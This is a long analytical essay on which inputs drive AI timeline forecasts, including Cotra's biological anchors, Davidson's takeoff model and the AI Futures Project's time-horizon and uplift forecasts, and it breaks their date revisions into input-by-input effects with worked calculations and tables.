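When Davidson redrew combinations of inputs that implied too much automation already, he kept the requirement and changed only the other inputs. He did this because Cotra's distribution already accounted for the fact that transformative AI did not seem close, and he did not want to count that evidence twice. The 10% date therefore relies on Cotra having adjusted the low end of her distribution correctly.

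### Did fixed halving times make Cotra's early tail too thin?

Cotra gave transformative AI an 8% chance of arriving before 2030. In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander points out that her model gave less than a 10% chance to timelines as short as today's typical median. He quotes Hobbhahn's criticism that the model was overconfident because it used single values for the halving times of computing prices and algorithmic requirements, instead of distributions that change over time.

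With fixed halving times, every draw has the same growth in effective compute, so only a low requirement can produce an early date. If the halving times vary, some draws combine an average requirement with fast progress, which can also produce an early date. Alexander thinks varying the halving times could have given more weight to very early dates.

A rough calculation suggests the effect would have been small. Suppose algorithmic efficiency doubles every 1, 2.5 or 6.25 years, with each value equally likely. Algorithms then gain 3.0, 1.2 or 0.5 orders of magnitude between 2020 and 2030. The middle value is close to Cotra's assumption, and her distribution has about 5 percentage points of probability per order of magnitude. The chance of arrival before 2030 is therefore about 17%, 8% or 4%, which averages to about 10%, compared with 8% for the middle value alone.

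Using a wide range of halving times adds only about two percentage points to Cotra's 8%, whereas assuming the fastest halving time with certainty would add nine. Her limits on algorithmic gains would make both increases smaller, because they allow only two orders of magnitude of improvement for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors.

Davidson's results suggest the same thing. He drew his growth inputs from ranges and let AI speed up research, yet his standard simulation reaches a 10% probability only in 2029.6. Part of the delay is because his target is more demanding than Cotra's, but he also centred his range for software progress on a rate as conservative as hers.

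Hobbhahn was right that fixed values understate the uncertainty. The larger problem for the early tail was that these values were too slow, and a distribution centred on them would have had most of the same error.

### How close is spending to the ceilings?

Cotra lets spending on one training run grow quickly until it reaches about $200 billion. Davidson's ceiling is about 1% of world GDP, or roughly $1 trillion. This fivefold higher ceiling adds only 0.7 orders of magnitude to the size of the largest run.

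In Cotra's model, effective compute doesn't grow much more slowly after reaching the ceiling. The *Takeoff speeds report* puts its growth at 0.36 orders of magnitude a year before the ceiling and 0.26 after, assuming slightly slower spending growth than the rate given earlier. At the post-ceiling rate, raising Cotra's ceiling to Davidson's would bring a distant date forward by about 2.7 years.

Spending has since grown much faster than she assumed, which makes the spending ceiling more important. If effective compute grows by one order of magnitude a year and spending accounts for about half of that, as in the current version of the Direct Approach, reaching the ceiling cuts the growth rate almost in half.

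In Davidson's model, the largest training run usually reaches the cap on its share of the world's AI chips before it reaches the dollar ceiling. In 2023 he thought the share could still rise by three or four orders of magnitude, but he expected room for only one or two by 2030. The share triples each year once investors recognize AI's economic potential, so growing by one or two orders of magnitude takes about two to four years. Most of his simulations reach full automation before a training run costs 1% of world GDP, so the dollar ceiling rarely affects his dates.

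Cotra's $200 billion ceiling is for a single training run, so companies' total capital spending can exceed it without any training run reaching it. Tom's Hardware reported that Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon planned a combined $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, more than three times her ceiling, but those plans also cover buildings, chips for serving customers, and equipment that will last for years.

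A single training run would still cost far less than either spending ceiling. *Slowdown After 2028*, an analysis of growth in training computation, describes a data centre built for OpenAI that would have 400,000 to 500,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in 2026, enough for a training run of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. The *Takeoff speeds report* quotes a rental price of $1 an hour for the A100, an older Nvidia chip. At that price the run would cost about $11 billion, or about 1/18 of Cotra's ceiling and 1/90 of Davidson's, and newer chips should do the same work for less.

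If spending on the largest run tripled every year, it would reach Cotra's ceiling in about 2.6 years and Davidson's in about four, so neither ceiling would affect a forecast date before about 2029. After that, Davidson's $1 trillion ceiling may be too high to matter, because it exceeds the total that those four companies planned to invest in 2026.

### What could slow growth before the ceiling?

Developers have increased computation partly by training for longer. Epoch AI estimates that the length of training runs for leading language models has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. Developers have economic reasons not to train for more than about nine months, and on current trends they will reach that limit around 2027, with a 90% range of 2025 to 2029.

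Longer training runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training computation since 2018, but if runs stopped getting longer, growth in effective compute would slow by much less than that, because algorithms also contribute to it. Alexander uses Epoch AI's data to put the growth in effective compute at 10.7-fold a year, with physical computation accounting for 3.6-fold and algorithms for the rest. If runs stopped getting longer, the total would fall to about 7.7-fold, and each order of magnitude would take 1.1 years instead of 1.0. Developers could also make up the difference by using more chips.

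The supply of chips may be a tighter limit. *Slowdown After 2028* calculates that the computing power of the largest training systems grew about 160-fold from 2022 to 2026, or 3.55-fold a year. The computing power of all AI chips sold each quarter has grown only about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page. The largest systems can keep growing faster than total supply only by taking a larger share of it. Once that share stops rising, growth in their physical computation would fall from 0.55 to about 0.40 orders of magnitude a year, even if total spending kept rising.

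Construction also takes longer as projects get bigger. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* argues that companies unsure of their returns will expand in steps, checking how each new product sells before they invest more. Each tenfold increase in scale adds to the lead time between starting a project and deploying the product. At 3.55-fold annual growth, a tenfold increase takes 1.8 years. If each tenfold increase added a year of lead time, it would take 2.8 years, and growth would slow by more than a third even if no company reached a spending limit.

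These constraints probably leave room for a lot of growth this decade. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI judged that developers could probably increase training computation by 2030 about as much as they did between GPT-2 and GPT-4. It expected electricity to become the first constraint, followed by chip manufacturing capacity.

### How much would a slowdown delay AI milestones?

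Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, estimate the effect on METR's time horizons. They assume that a system's horizon depends on effective compute and that algorithmic progress depends only on the computation available for experiments. Horizons and OpenAI's research computation both grew at steady rates up to 2025. Given those assumptions,

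future horizon growth = (past horizon growth / past compute growth) × future compute growth

If computation grows half as fast, horizons also grow half as fast. A slowdown reduces both the size of training runs and the number of experiments that lead to better algorithms.

To project future computation, Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's own spending forecasts, as reported in the press. These stay close to the past trend until about 2028, then slow down. Compared with continuing the trend, they delay the milestones as follows:

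| Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|
| One-week tasks, 50% success | 2 years |
| One-month tasks, 50% success | 4 years, from 2029 to 2033 |
| One-month tasks, 80% success | 7 years |

Longer horizons and higher success rates come later, so more of the growth they need has to happen after 2028.

Whitfill and colleagues checked the assumption about effective compute by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Within a family, the algorithms stay nearly the same and only the computation changes. Ten times the training computation lengthened the horizon about 2.8-fold. A straight line on a logarithmic scale fits the results well, but they show signs of shrinking gains for the largest models. Allowing for this raises the delay for one-week tasks from two years to seven, so the size of the delay is much less certain than the general pattern.

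The assumption about algorithms is more doubtful. If the model includes human researchers, halving compute growth still slows horizon growth by about 45%, instead of 50%. But the model rules out AI researchers accelerating progress on a limited supply of chips, and these delays will be too long if AI labour can replace many experiments. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced METR's time horizons, also predicts that more investment in algorithms will make up for part of a slowdown in compute growth.

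The trend they start from, in which horizons double every seven months, now looks too slow as well. Suppose AI can do one-hour tasks at the start of 2026 and the growth rate halves from 2028. Reaching one-month tasks (about 167 working hours) takes 7.4 doublings. With a doubling time of seven months, the slowdown adds 2.3 years. With a doubling time of four months, six of those doublings happen before 2028, and the slowdown adds less than six months. Faster present growth therefore also makes a forecast less sensitive to later changes in the growth rate.

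Errors in the current horizon matter relatively more for near milestones than for distant ones. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* calculates that a doubling time twice as long would delay the one-month-task milestone by 4.8 years, while a current horizon half as long would delay it by 0.6 years. For a milestone two doublings away, the delays would be about 1.2 and 0.6 years.

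A pause in AI development delays near milestones more than distant ones, which is the opposite of what a slowdown in computation does. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that stops research while its computation keeps growing. When the laboratory resumes, it has more computation than when it stopped, so it makes up the lost work faster. If computation grows 2.5-fold a year, the paper's equations imply that a one-year pause starting now would delay a milestone otherwise one year away by about six months, and one three years away by about five weeks.

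## Which inputs turn out to matter little?

An input can have little effect on a forecast because another input already determines the date, the forecaster refits the model to the same history whenever the input changes, the input has little weight, or the model's equations obscure its effect. Only the last reason is a warning about the model itself. But any of these inputs can start to matter when other settings change.

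### When something else runs out first

In Davidson's model, automating a job takes enough computation to train a capable AI and to run enough copies to replace the workers. Running the copies is the cheaper part. The *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that matching the brain's speed takes ten A100 chips, which together rent for about $10 an hour. Davidson therefore ignores the cost of running AI when he measures how many tasks it can do, although he notes that heavy demand for chips could push prices back up.

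Overestimating the number of human researchers by a factor of 10 or 100 would leave the forecast date almost unchanged, because AI could replace even that many researchers as soon as developers had trained it. By Davidson's default figures, the chips needed for training could then run about 10 trillion copies of the AI, or more than 1,000 for every person alive.

The number of workers to replace could matter more if extra thinking time can substitute for training, because developers would then have a use for the spare chips. Suppose a hundred times the thinking time makes up for a training run ten times too small, with no limit to this trade-off, and the same chips train and run the AI. A hundredfold increase in the number of workers then raises the training requirement almost fivefold. At Davidson's two years of delay per tenfold increase in the requirement, that pushes back full automation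 by a little over a year.

The physical limit on how much computation a dollar can buy also has little effect, as long as it is high enough. Suppose a dollar can never buy more than 10^25 FLOP. At Davidson's spending ceiling of about $1 trillion, developers could still afford a run of 10^37 FLOP, ten times his default requirement, even without better algorithms. Raising the limit further should therefore hardly change the date, unless progress slows long before reaching it. If the requirement were 10^41 FLOP, however, better algorithms would have to make up a factor of 10,000, and the limit could determine whether full automation ever arrives. Limits closer to today's prices matter even in ordinary cases, as nostalgebraist's test of Cotra's model showed.

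### When the forecaster refits the model to the same history

The penalty for duplicated research effort makes no difference while research grows steadily, because the forecaster adjusts the returns to research to fit past progress. It does matter a lot for the length of takeoff in Davidson's model.

For example, suppose research input and software efficiency have both grown by 20% a year. The next table uses GATE's research equation, without the limit on software, refitted to this history for three values of λ, the exponent that represents the penalty. It shows what happens if research input suddenly jumps tenfold and then continues to grow by 20% a year.

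| λ | Software growth if nothing changes | Immediate speed-up after the jump | Time until software is 3.2 times better than without the jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no penalty) | 20% a year | 10-fold | 1.5 years |
| 2/3 | 20% a year | 4.6-fold | 3.1 years |
| 1/2 | 20% a year | 3.2-fold | 4.9 years |

In all three cases software eventually becomes ten times better than it would have been without the jump. The penalty affects only how long this takes.

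It is also unclear whether the historical penalty applies to AI's help. *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds (2023)* notes that the name suggests a penalty for working in parallel, but the formula applies it to all research effort. If AI automated coding, and coding took up half of the research cycle, the same researchers would finish in half the time with no more duplication. At λ = 2/3, however, the formula would count their doubled effort as only a 1.6-fold increase. If the penalty comes from duplication, the model underestimates this kind of help.

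### When the input carries little weight

Cotra's evolution anchor is probably the least certain number in her report. It counts only the computation in animals' nervous systems. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that rerunning evolution would also require simulating the animals' surroundings, though he could not say how much computation this would add. The video game Minecraft needs hardware capable of about 500 billion FLOP per second, while simulating a realistic planet might be far beyond any current supercomputer.

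A commenter on Sempere's post tried to estimate how much computation simulating the environment would take. The neurons take about 10^25 FLOP for each simulated second, so adding 4 × 10^24 for the environment would not change the order of magnitude. Spread over the Earth's surface, that addition would provide about 10^12 FLOP per second for each ten-metre square, roughly what a good graphics card provides. The commenter thought this was probably detailed enough. But providing that much for every nematode worm instead would raise the anchor by about seven orders of magnitude.

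In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt collected such criticisms and found proposed replacements as high as 10^60 FLOP, for a simulation of every molecule. They preferred the researcher Ege Erdil's approach, which estimates how much computation the energy Earth receives from the sun could have powered. Erdil used the theoretical minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information, made several deductions for inefficiency, and got about 10^45 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical minimum with the energy a human body or brain uses per FLOP, reasoning that the average joule of sunlight did less computing than a joule of food.

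Ahuja and Schmidt's upper bound is about 2 × 10^40 FLOP based on the body's power use and 6 × 10^40 based on the brain's, compared with Cotra's 10^41. Their best guesses are much lower, at about 2 × 10^37 and 9 × 10^37. These figures are shaky, and Ahuja and Schmidt describe the work as an unpolished draft. The Earth's energy budget is about 4 × 10^24 joules a year, and a body runs on about 100 watts. If the brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, a billion years of that energy would power about 4 × 10^46 FLOP. The body-based upper bound therefore presumably includes deductions of about six orders of magnitude for energy that did no computing.

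They did not recalculate Cotra's overall median, but a rough estimate is possible. Under her assumptions about hardware, spending and algorithms, developers could meet a requirement of about 10^37 FLOP on this anchor by 2052. Suppose the anchor's possible values are spread around its median with a standard deviation of three orders of magnitude. The table shows how much of the anchor's 10% weight then counts towards arrival by 2052, and how far the overall median moves.

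| Median of the evolution anchor | Share of total probability counted by 2052 | Change in the overall median |
|---|---|---|
| 10^41 FLOP (Cotra) | 0.9 points | None |
| 2 × 10^40 FLOP | 1.4 points | About 4 months earlier |
| 2 × 10^37 to 9 × 10^37 FLOP | 3.8 to 4.7 points | 2 to 2.5 years earlier |
| 10^47 FLOP or more | Almost none | 7 to 14 months later |

The delay in the last row is 7 months if Cotra's forecast keeps gaining probability as fast as it does just before 2052, and 14 months if it gains it at the slower average rate of the following decades. Raising the anchor to 10^60 FLOP has the same effect as raising it to 10^47, because hardly any of the anchor's probability counts by 2052 in either case. This fits the commenter's recollection that adding six orders of magnitude made little difference in Cotra's spreadsheet.

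The evolution anchor matters more to people who use it as an upper limit on what transformative AI could require. Sempere uses it this way because he thinks that as much computation as evolution used would very probably be enough to produce human-level intelligence. He suggests that readers change their views by 0.1% to 10%, depending on how much they rely on the anchor, or by more if it is central to their thinking. The anchor also matters more for distant dates. By 2100, developers in Cotra's model could meet a requirement of around 10^40 FLOP on this anchor, so raising its median by six orders of magnitude would lower her 78% probability of arrival by then by almost four percentage points.

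The anchor's uncertainty has little effect on the median only because the anchor has little weight. Estimates of the brain's speed are also extremely uncertain, ranging from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP per second according to Ahuja and Schmidt. An error in that speed matters much more, because every other anchor depends on it.

### When the equations hide the input

In 2025, before its current model, the AI Futures Project published a scenario called AI 2027 with an accompanying timelines forecast. The forecast predicts when there will be a superhuman coder, an AI that can do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and 30 times as cheaply as a person. The simpler of its two methods starts from METR's 80% time horizon, which it takes to be 15 minutes, and assumes the first doubling takes 4.5 months. The method assigns about 40% probability to a curve on which each doubling takes 10% less time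 than the last.

The physicist who writes as titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, shows that this curve always reaches an infinite horizon after

T₀ / α

where T₀ is the first doubling time and α is the share by which each doubling time shrinks. With T₀ at 4.5 months and α at 0.1, this takes 45 months. Neither the starting horizon nor the horizon a superhuman coder needs appears in the formula. One could start from a nanosecond, require a trillion years, and still get a superhuman coder before the end of 2029.

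The next table compares this curve with exponential growth. It leaves out any help from AI and counts a month as 167 working hours. Lifland required a horizon of 10 years, while another forecaster on the project required 1.5 months.

| Starting horizon | Required horizon | Exponential growth | Each doubling takes 10% less time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1.5 months | 45 months | 29 months |
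| 15 minutes | 10 years | 73 months | 37 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 1.5 months | 206 months | 45 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 10 years | 234 months | 45 months |

Shortening the starting horizon by a factor of 60 billion delays the forecast date by over 13 years if growth is exponential, but by only 8 to 16 months if it follows the steeper curve.

A Reddit user tried 15 nanoseconds in the full simulation. The most likely date was still the middle of 2026, but the median was 2035, because much of the probability was on slower curves. So the part of the forecast that produced the early dates barely depended on this input, though the forecast as a whole depended on it more. The most likely date is a poor guide to sensitivity. In the project's other method, titotal found that removing AI's help with research left the peak of Lifland's distribution in about the same place but delayed his median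 by four years.

Lifland first defended the simulation by saying that medians of 2027 and 2035 are very different results. He later agreed that it behaved unreasonably when the horizon started very low. He explained that he would have put a much lower probability on such steep growth if AI could only do much shorter tasks, so his settings in effect depended on the current horizon. He and Kokotajlo paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes, but they still considered faster-than-exponential growth plausible and superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility.

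Their defence is reasonable for small errors in the starting horizon. When the required horizon is 1.5 months, halving the starting horizon to 7.5 minutes delays the forecast by 1.6 months, compared with 4.5 months under exponential growth. Neither delay is large. But if the right curve depends on the current horizon, anyone who changes the horizon also has to reconsider the curve, and the model includes no method for doing that.

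The bigger problem is that the date depended heavily on α, which the original forecast fixed at 10%. Lowering α to 5% would double the time to an infinite horizon, from 45 to 90 months. METR's data didn't determine the shape of the curve either. titotal fitted two faster-than-exponential curves to the data, each with three adjustable parameters, and they fit almost equally well. One curve reached an infinite horizon by 2030, while the other was still at a few months. Lifland's next version let α vary and usually delayed the start of the steep growth. Its two methods gave median dates of 2029 and 2030.

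The authors had always preferred the second method and correctly argued that the shape of the curve mattered less there, because this method uses the curve over a shorter range, from a horizon of about 2.5 hours to about 100 hours. With a first doubling time of 3 months, that takes 16 months with exponential growth and 13 with the steeper curve. The method then adds direct guesses for the remaining steps, which total about two years, so much of the date depends on those guesses.

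The second method started from RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks in machine learning, and predicted when AI would reach a score of 1.5, the estimated level of the best human. The forecasters assumed that AI's scores would eventually level off at 2.0, and reported that changing this ceiling to anything from 1.75 to 2.25 made little difference. The test could hardly have revealed a problem, because it covered only ceilings above 1.5, and AI would never reach the target if its scores leveled off below that, at 1.4 for example.

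Even that change would not have affected the final forecast, because the simulation used the forecasters' own ranges for when AI would reach the target score, not the fitted curve. Lifland said the fitted curve had informed these ranges, and agreed to make the adjustment clear.

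## When forecasters changed their dates, which inputs had changed?

Cotra and the AI Futures developers have moved their dates earlier, as has a 2025 update to Davidson's model. The shifts range from a year and a half to eleven years, and a lower training requirement probably explains most of each one. The best-known retrospective instead cites slow assumed growth and, above all, an underestimate of algorithmic progress.

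Revisions have an advantage over sensitivity tests because the size of each change reflects what the forecaster learned, rather than someone's choice of how far to vary an input. But a revision shows only which beliefs changed, not whether the new ones are right, and forecasters rarely say how many years each change moved the forecast.

### Cotra's move from 2050 to 2040

In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (2022), Cotra moved her median date for transformative AI earlier by about ten years. Her old and new medians are her overall judgement, not the output of her spreadsheet, although the two were close in 2020.

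| Probability of transformative AI | Date in 2020 | Date in 2022 | Years earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2032 | 2026 | 6 |
| 15% | 2036 | 2030 | 6 |
| 50% | 2050 | 2040 | 10 |
| 60% | 2064 | 2050 | 14 |

As in Davidson's simulations, the later percentiles moved further. Cotra gives seven reasons for the change, roughly in order of importance:

1. Transformative AI might need to do less than she had thought. An AI that automates most machine-learning research could quickly help to build one that automates the rest of science.
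2. Such an AI would not have to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which had been her main reason for expecting long training horizons.
3. She gave explicit weight to a scaled-up language model, which gets feedback about once per subjective second. Her short-horizon anchor had averaged 32 seconds.
4. Commercial success would draw more money into AI research, and AI might do some of the research itself.
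5. Deep learning had kept improving with scale for two more years.
6. Scores on some benchmarks had risen faster than forecasters expected.
7. A dollar had bought nearly ten times as much computation in 2020 as she had assumed.

Only the last reason includes a number the model can use directly. Ten times as much computation per dollar has the same effect as making every requirement ten times smaller, which moves the 2020 median from 2052 to about 2049. Moving the median to 2040 would mean lowering every requirement by about 4.5 orders of magnitude, because her original curve stood at about 27% in 2040 and each order of magnitude adds 5 percentage points toward the 50% needed.

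That leaves 3.5 orders of magnitude for the other six reasons. Based on the medians in Cotra's text, moving from her medium-horizon anchor to the short one would account for about that much by itself, so the first two reasons could explain most or all of it. This fits her ranking, but she doesn't say how much each reason contributed.

Cotra did not list a faster measured rate of algorithmic progress among her reasons for moving her forecast to 2040, though critics now blame that input most. Her fourth reason does allow for faster progress in future. One reader asked whether she still assumed that efficiency doubled every 2.5 years, since newer data suggested it was doubling every year.

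Another reader objected that Cotra's first and most important reason for her revision treats human labour as the main bottleneck in AI research. He said the gains on two of the benchmarks that had surprised forecasters came from fairly simple, mostly familiar techniques combined with a huge amount of computation. If experiments are the bottleneck, automating researchers speeds up progress less, and transforming the world would take AI closer to Cotra's original target. Her reason therefore depends on substitutability, even though her 2020 model has no such input.

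Some evidence pointed to later dates. Cotra had assumed that the data needed to train a network with N parameters grows as N^0.8, but the Chinchilla results suggested that it grows as N. If the two rules agree for a network the size of GPT-3, the Chinchilla rule requires four times as much data for a network a thousand times larger. This increase of 0.6 orders of magnitude would cancel more than half of the correction for cheaper computation.

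A reader found this backwards, since discovering a better way to train models can hardly increase the compute needed for a given level of performance. Whether the estimate rises or falls depends on what the forecaster holds fixed. Cotra fixes the size of the network by comparison with the brain, so her estimate rises if a network of that size should be trained on more data. It would fall if she fixed the level of performance instead. The reader's approach seems more sensible, because developers can train a smaller network for longer.

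Cotra also names pressures on her judgement unrelated to the inputs. She had a motive to revise her dates slowly, because a large revision would make her earlier view look less reasonable. But most of her social circle expected transformative AI soon, and she had heard constant criticism that her dates were too late and almost none that they were too early.

### Two changes to Davidson's model

The effects of the changed inputs are easier to separate in the 2025 update to Davidson's model, which Astral Codex Ten attributes to John Crox, because Crox ran the model with each of his two main changes separately. One change raised growth in effective compute from about 2.5-fold a year to about 12-fold, based on Epoch AI's measurements. The other lowered the requirement for full automation from 10^36 FLOP to 2 × 10^32, based on what AI could already do in late 2024.

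| Settings | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| Original | 2040 |
| Faster growth only | Late 2034 |
| Lower requirement only | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |

The starting date of 2040 comes from a single run of the website's model, so it differs from the 2043 median of Davidson's simulations.

Faster growth saves about 5 years by itself and the lower requirement saves 8, which adds up to 13. Together they save only about 11. The two changes overlap, because faster growth saves less time when there is less distance to cover. The credit each one gets therefore depends on which the analyst changes first. Taking "late" to mean about four-fifths of the way through the year gives these figures:

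| Order of changes | Years credited to growth | Years credited to the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Growth first | 5.2 | 6.0 |
| Requirement first | 3.2 | 8.0 |
| Average | 4.2 | 7.0 |

When each input's effect is averaged over every possible order of changing the inputs, faster growth accounts for roughly 4 years of the shift and the lower requirement for 7. These averages are called Shapley values.

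All of these dates are approximate, but rounding is unlikely to change the ranking. With only two changes, the difference between their credits equals the difference between the dates each produces alone, here 2032 and late 2034, so errors in the starting date or the final date cancel out.

Crox says growth was responsible for about half of the change. That is close to growth's 46% share of the total when it is changed first. When growth is changed last, its share is 29%, and the average is 38%.

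### Where did the lower requirement come from?

Crox assumed that the best systems of late 2024, such as OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. He estimated their effective compute at about 10^27 FLOP. Davidson thinks it takes about two orders of magnitude more compute to get from 1% to 20% automation, and four more to get to 100%. If each doubling of the automated share below 20% takes the same growth in compute, a system at 2.5% has covered 0.6 of those six orders. The remaining 5.4 orders put full automation at a little over 2 × 10^32 FLOP.

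The 2.5% is a guess, informed by METR's research engineering tasks and interviews with AI researchers, and Crox considers anything from 1% to 10% plausible. Across that range, the requirement changes by only 1.5 orders of magnitude, from 10^33 FLOP at 1% to about 3 × 10^31 at 10%. Crox also applies a share of research tasks to thresholds that Davidson set for the whole economy. In Davidson's example, AI's share of AI research is twice its share of other work, and correcting for this mismatch would raise the requirement only about threefold.

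The size of the gap matters much more. When a forecaster starts from what AI can do today, each extra order of magnitude in the gap raises the compute requirement by an order of magnitude. If Schneider-Joseph's objections to Davidson's evidence are right, getting from 20% to 100% might take eight orders of magnitude instead of four. The same calculation would then give about 2 × 10^36 FLOP, slightly more than Davidson originally assumed, and the seven years credited to the lower requirement would disappear. So the larger part of this revision depends on the size of a gap that Davidson called very important and very uncertain.

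### Was slow growth the real mistake?

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander attributes nearly all of the error to the assumed growth rates. He uses Crox's comparison of the rates that Cotra and Davidson assumed with those that Epoch AI later measured. In this table, the assumed rate for physical computation is the total rate divided by the rate for algorithms.

| Yearly growth | Cotra and Davidson | Epoch AI |
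|---|---|---|
| Physical computation | About 2.8-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | About 1.3-fold | 3.0-fold |
| Effective compute | 3.6-fold | 10.7-fold |

The assumed total of 3.6-fold is higher than the 2.5-fold that Crox gives for the website's settings and that Cotra's post-2025 rates imply. The higher figure may include the faster spending growth that Cotra expected before 2025. Using 2.5-fold instead would make the error larger.

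By this comparison, algorithms account for about three quarters of the shortfall, measured in orders of magnitude. Alexander thinks both forecasters did well on spending and on the price of computation. They left out the lengthening of training runs, and that omission is enough to explain the rest of the shortfall.

Cotra's estimate of algorithmic progress was too low for two reasons. The image classifiers in her main source improved about 1.7-fold a year, but she assumed a slower rate, which explains about a third of the error. The rest arose because the source measured progress at matching a 2012 image classifier, which had become an easy task. Alexander cites later research in which the rate of progress varies about tenfold between tasks and is slow on easy ones, where researchers have already found the best improvements.

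The growth inputs were badly off, and Alexander is right about which one was worst. But he also says that putting Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model gives a date of 2030. In Crox's runs, those numbers alone give late 2034. The model gives 2030 or earlier only with the lower requirement as well, which Alexander does not mention.

His diagnosis works better for Cotra's model than for Davidson's. In the simple formula T = R / g, which leaves out spending ceilings and any help from AI, the same two changes have very different effects. The next table starts from 10^27 FLOP at the end of 2024.

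| Growth | Requirement (FLOP) | Simple formula | Davidson's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 10^36 | 2047 | 2040 |
| 12-fold | 10^36 | 2033 | Late 2034 |
| 2.5-fold | 2 × 10^32 | 2038 | 2032 |
| 12-fold | 2 × 10^32 | Late 2029 | Late 2028 |

In the formula, growth accounts for about 11 years and the requirement for 6, averaged over both orders, so the ranking reverses. This is probably because slow growth doesn't last in Davidson's model. A lower requirement brings forward both the jump in investment and AI's help with research, so it also causes some of the faster growth. In Cotra's model, by contrast, a growth rate that is too low stays too low for decades.

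The website's model may also understate the effect of growth. It caps the largest training run at 10% of the world's AI chips. With the original settings, the run reaches that cap around 2029, after which physical computation grows by only about 25% a year. Crox made the share grow faster but lists no change to the cap, so the run presumably reaches it around 2025. For physical computation, his faster growth therefore mostly means reaching the cap sooner. In a model where the growth continued, it would account for more of the change in his forecast.

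Retrospectives also call for caution because only some inputs have been tested. Growth from 2020 to 2025 has been measured, but nobody will know the training requirement until someone builds the system. The old forecasts clearly got the growth rates wrong, but that may not be their largest error.

### Why the update has several headline dates

Crox gives late 2028, 2027–28 and "around 2030" as dates for full automation. The website's model produces late 2028 with both changes. The other dates come from three scenarios he worked out in spreadsheets, where he could slow growth year by year but had to leave out most of AI's help with research.

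| Scenario | Research tasks automated in 2024 | Gap from 1% to 100% (orders of magnitude) | Growth | Full automation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 10% | 4.5 | Stays at current rates | 2026 |
| Central | 2.5% | 6 | Slows moderately | 2027–28 |
| Conservative | 1% | 8 | Slows sharply | 2035 |

Crox describes 2030 as the mean. It is probably a simple average of the three dates, which is about 2029.5, rather than the median of a distribution or the result of any run. It is later than the central scenario's date only because the conservative scenario's date is so much later.

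The aggressive date was almost certainly too early. In August 2026 the AI Futures developers still expected an automated coder to arrive only in the future, and that is a much narrower milestone than full automation.

### Why the AI Futures dates moved in April 2026

In its April update, AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030. The developers had made several changes to the inputs:

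- They switched to METR's newer version of its time-horizon measurements, in which recent growth is faster.
- They added results for Gemini 3, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.
- They shortened their estimate of the present doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 for Kokotajlo and 4.5 for Lifland.
- Kokotajlo cut the horizon he thinks an automated coder needs from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him.

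The first two changes are mostly reasons for the third, so Kokotajlo's revision is mainly a change in two inputs, the doubling time and the required horizon. The formula for shrinking doubling times gives a rough estimate of how much each input moved his forecast. As before, AI starts at one-hour tasks, and q is the ratio of each doubling time to the previous one. Each input's share of the shift is the average of its effect when changed first and its effect when changed second.

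| Change | Months earlier if q = 0.9 | Months earlier if q = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time of 4 months instead of 5.5 | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Required horizon of 1 year instead of 3 | 2.3 | 7.5 |
| Both | 12.9 | 25.2 |

The published change of about 18 months lies between the two totals. The doubling time accounts for 70% to 80% of the change, and the cut in the required horizon, though it sounds more dramatic, accounts for the rest.

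Lifland's revision supports this. He shortened his doubling time by less than Kokotajlo did, and the update lists no change to his required horizon, yet his median moved by at least as much. His required horizon is far longer than Kokotajlo's, so a given cut in doubling time moves his forecast earlier by more months.

The developers shortened the doubling time in April but left their projections of computation as they were in December, so in this model the revision lowers the effective compute needed for an automated coder. If horizons double in 4 months instead of 5.5 while compute grows at the same rate, each doubling takes 27% less growth in compute, measured in orders of magnitude.

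The two inputs were also linked through Claude Opus 4.6. Its measured horizon helped shorten the doubling time, and Kokotajlo lowered the required horizon because the model impressed him. This is not necessarily double counting, since one input concerns the pace of progress and the other concerns how useful a model with a given horizon is. But if Opus 4.6 turned out to be less useful than it seemed, both changes would partly reverse.

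The developers also cite evidence that is not an input to the model. Annualised revenue from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had passed $2.5 billion nine months after its release, and some researchers at AI companies still expected automated research sooner than the developers did.

### A new method and similar dates in August 2026

By August the developers had changed their method much more than their dates. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Kokotajlo and fellow developer Brendan Halstead report slightly earlier forecasts. They now set the requirement for an automated coder in three ways and combine the results. One way still uses time horizons, another uses the leading AI company's revenue, and the third, which they weight most heavily, uses coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers' work.

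The simplest version of the uplift method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimates that uplift is 2 today and that uplift minus one doubles every 5 months, and he thinks an automated coder means an uplift of 20. Uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months. That gives May 2028, close to his April median. The next table changes one of his inputs at a time to other values the developers mention.

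| Change | Months until an automated coder |
|---|---|
| None | 21 |
| Doubling time of 3.5 months | 15 |
| Required uplift of 32 | 25 |
| Present uplift of 4 | 13 |
| Present uplift of 1.04 | 44 |

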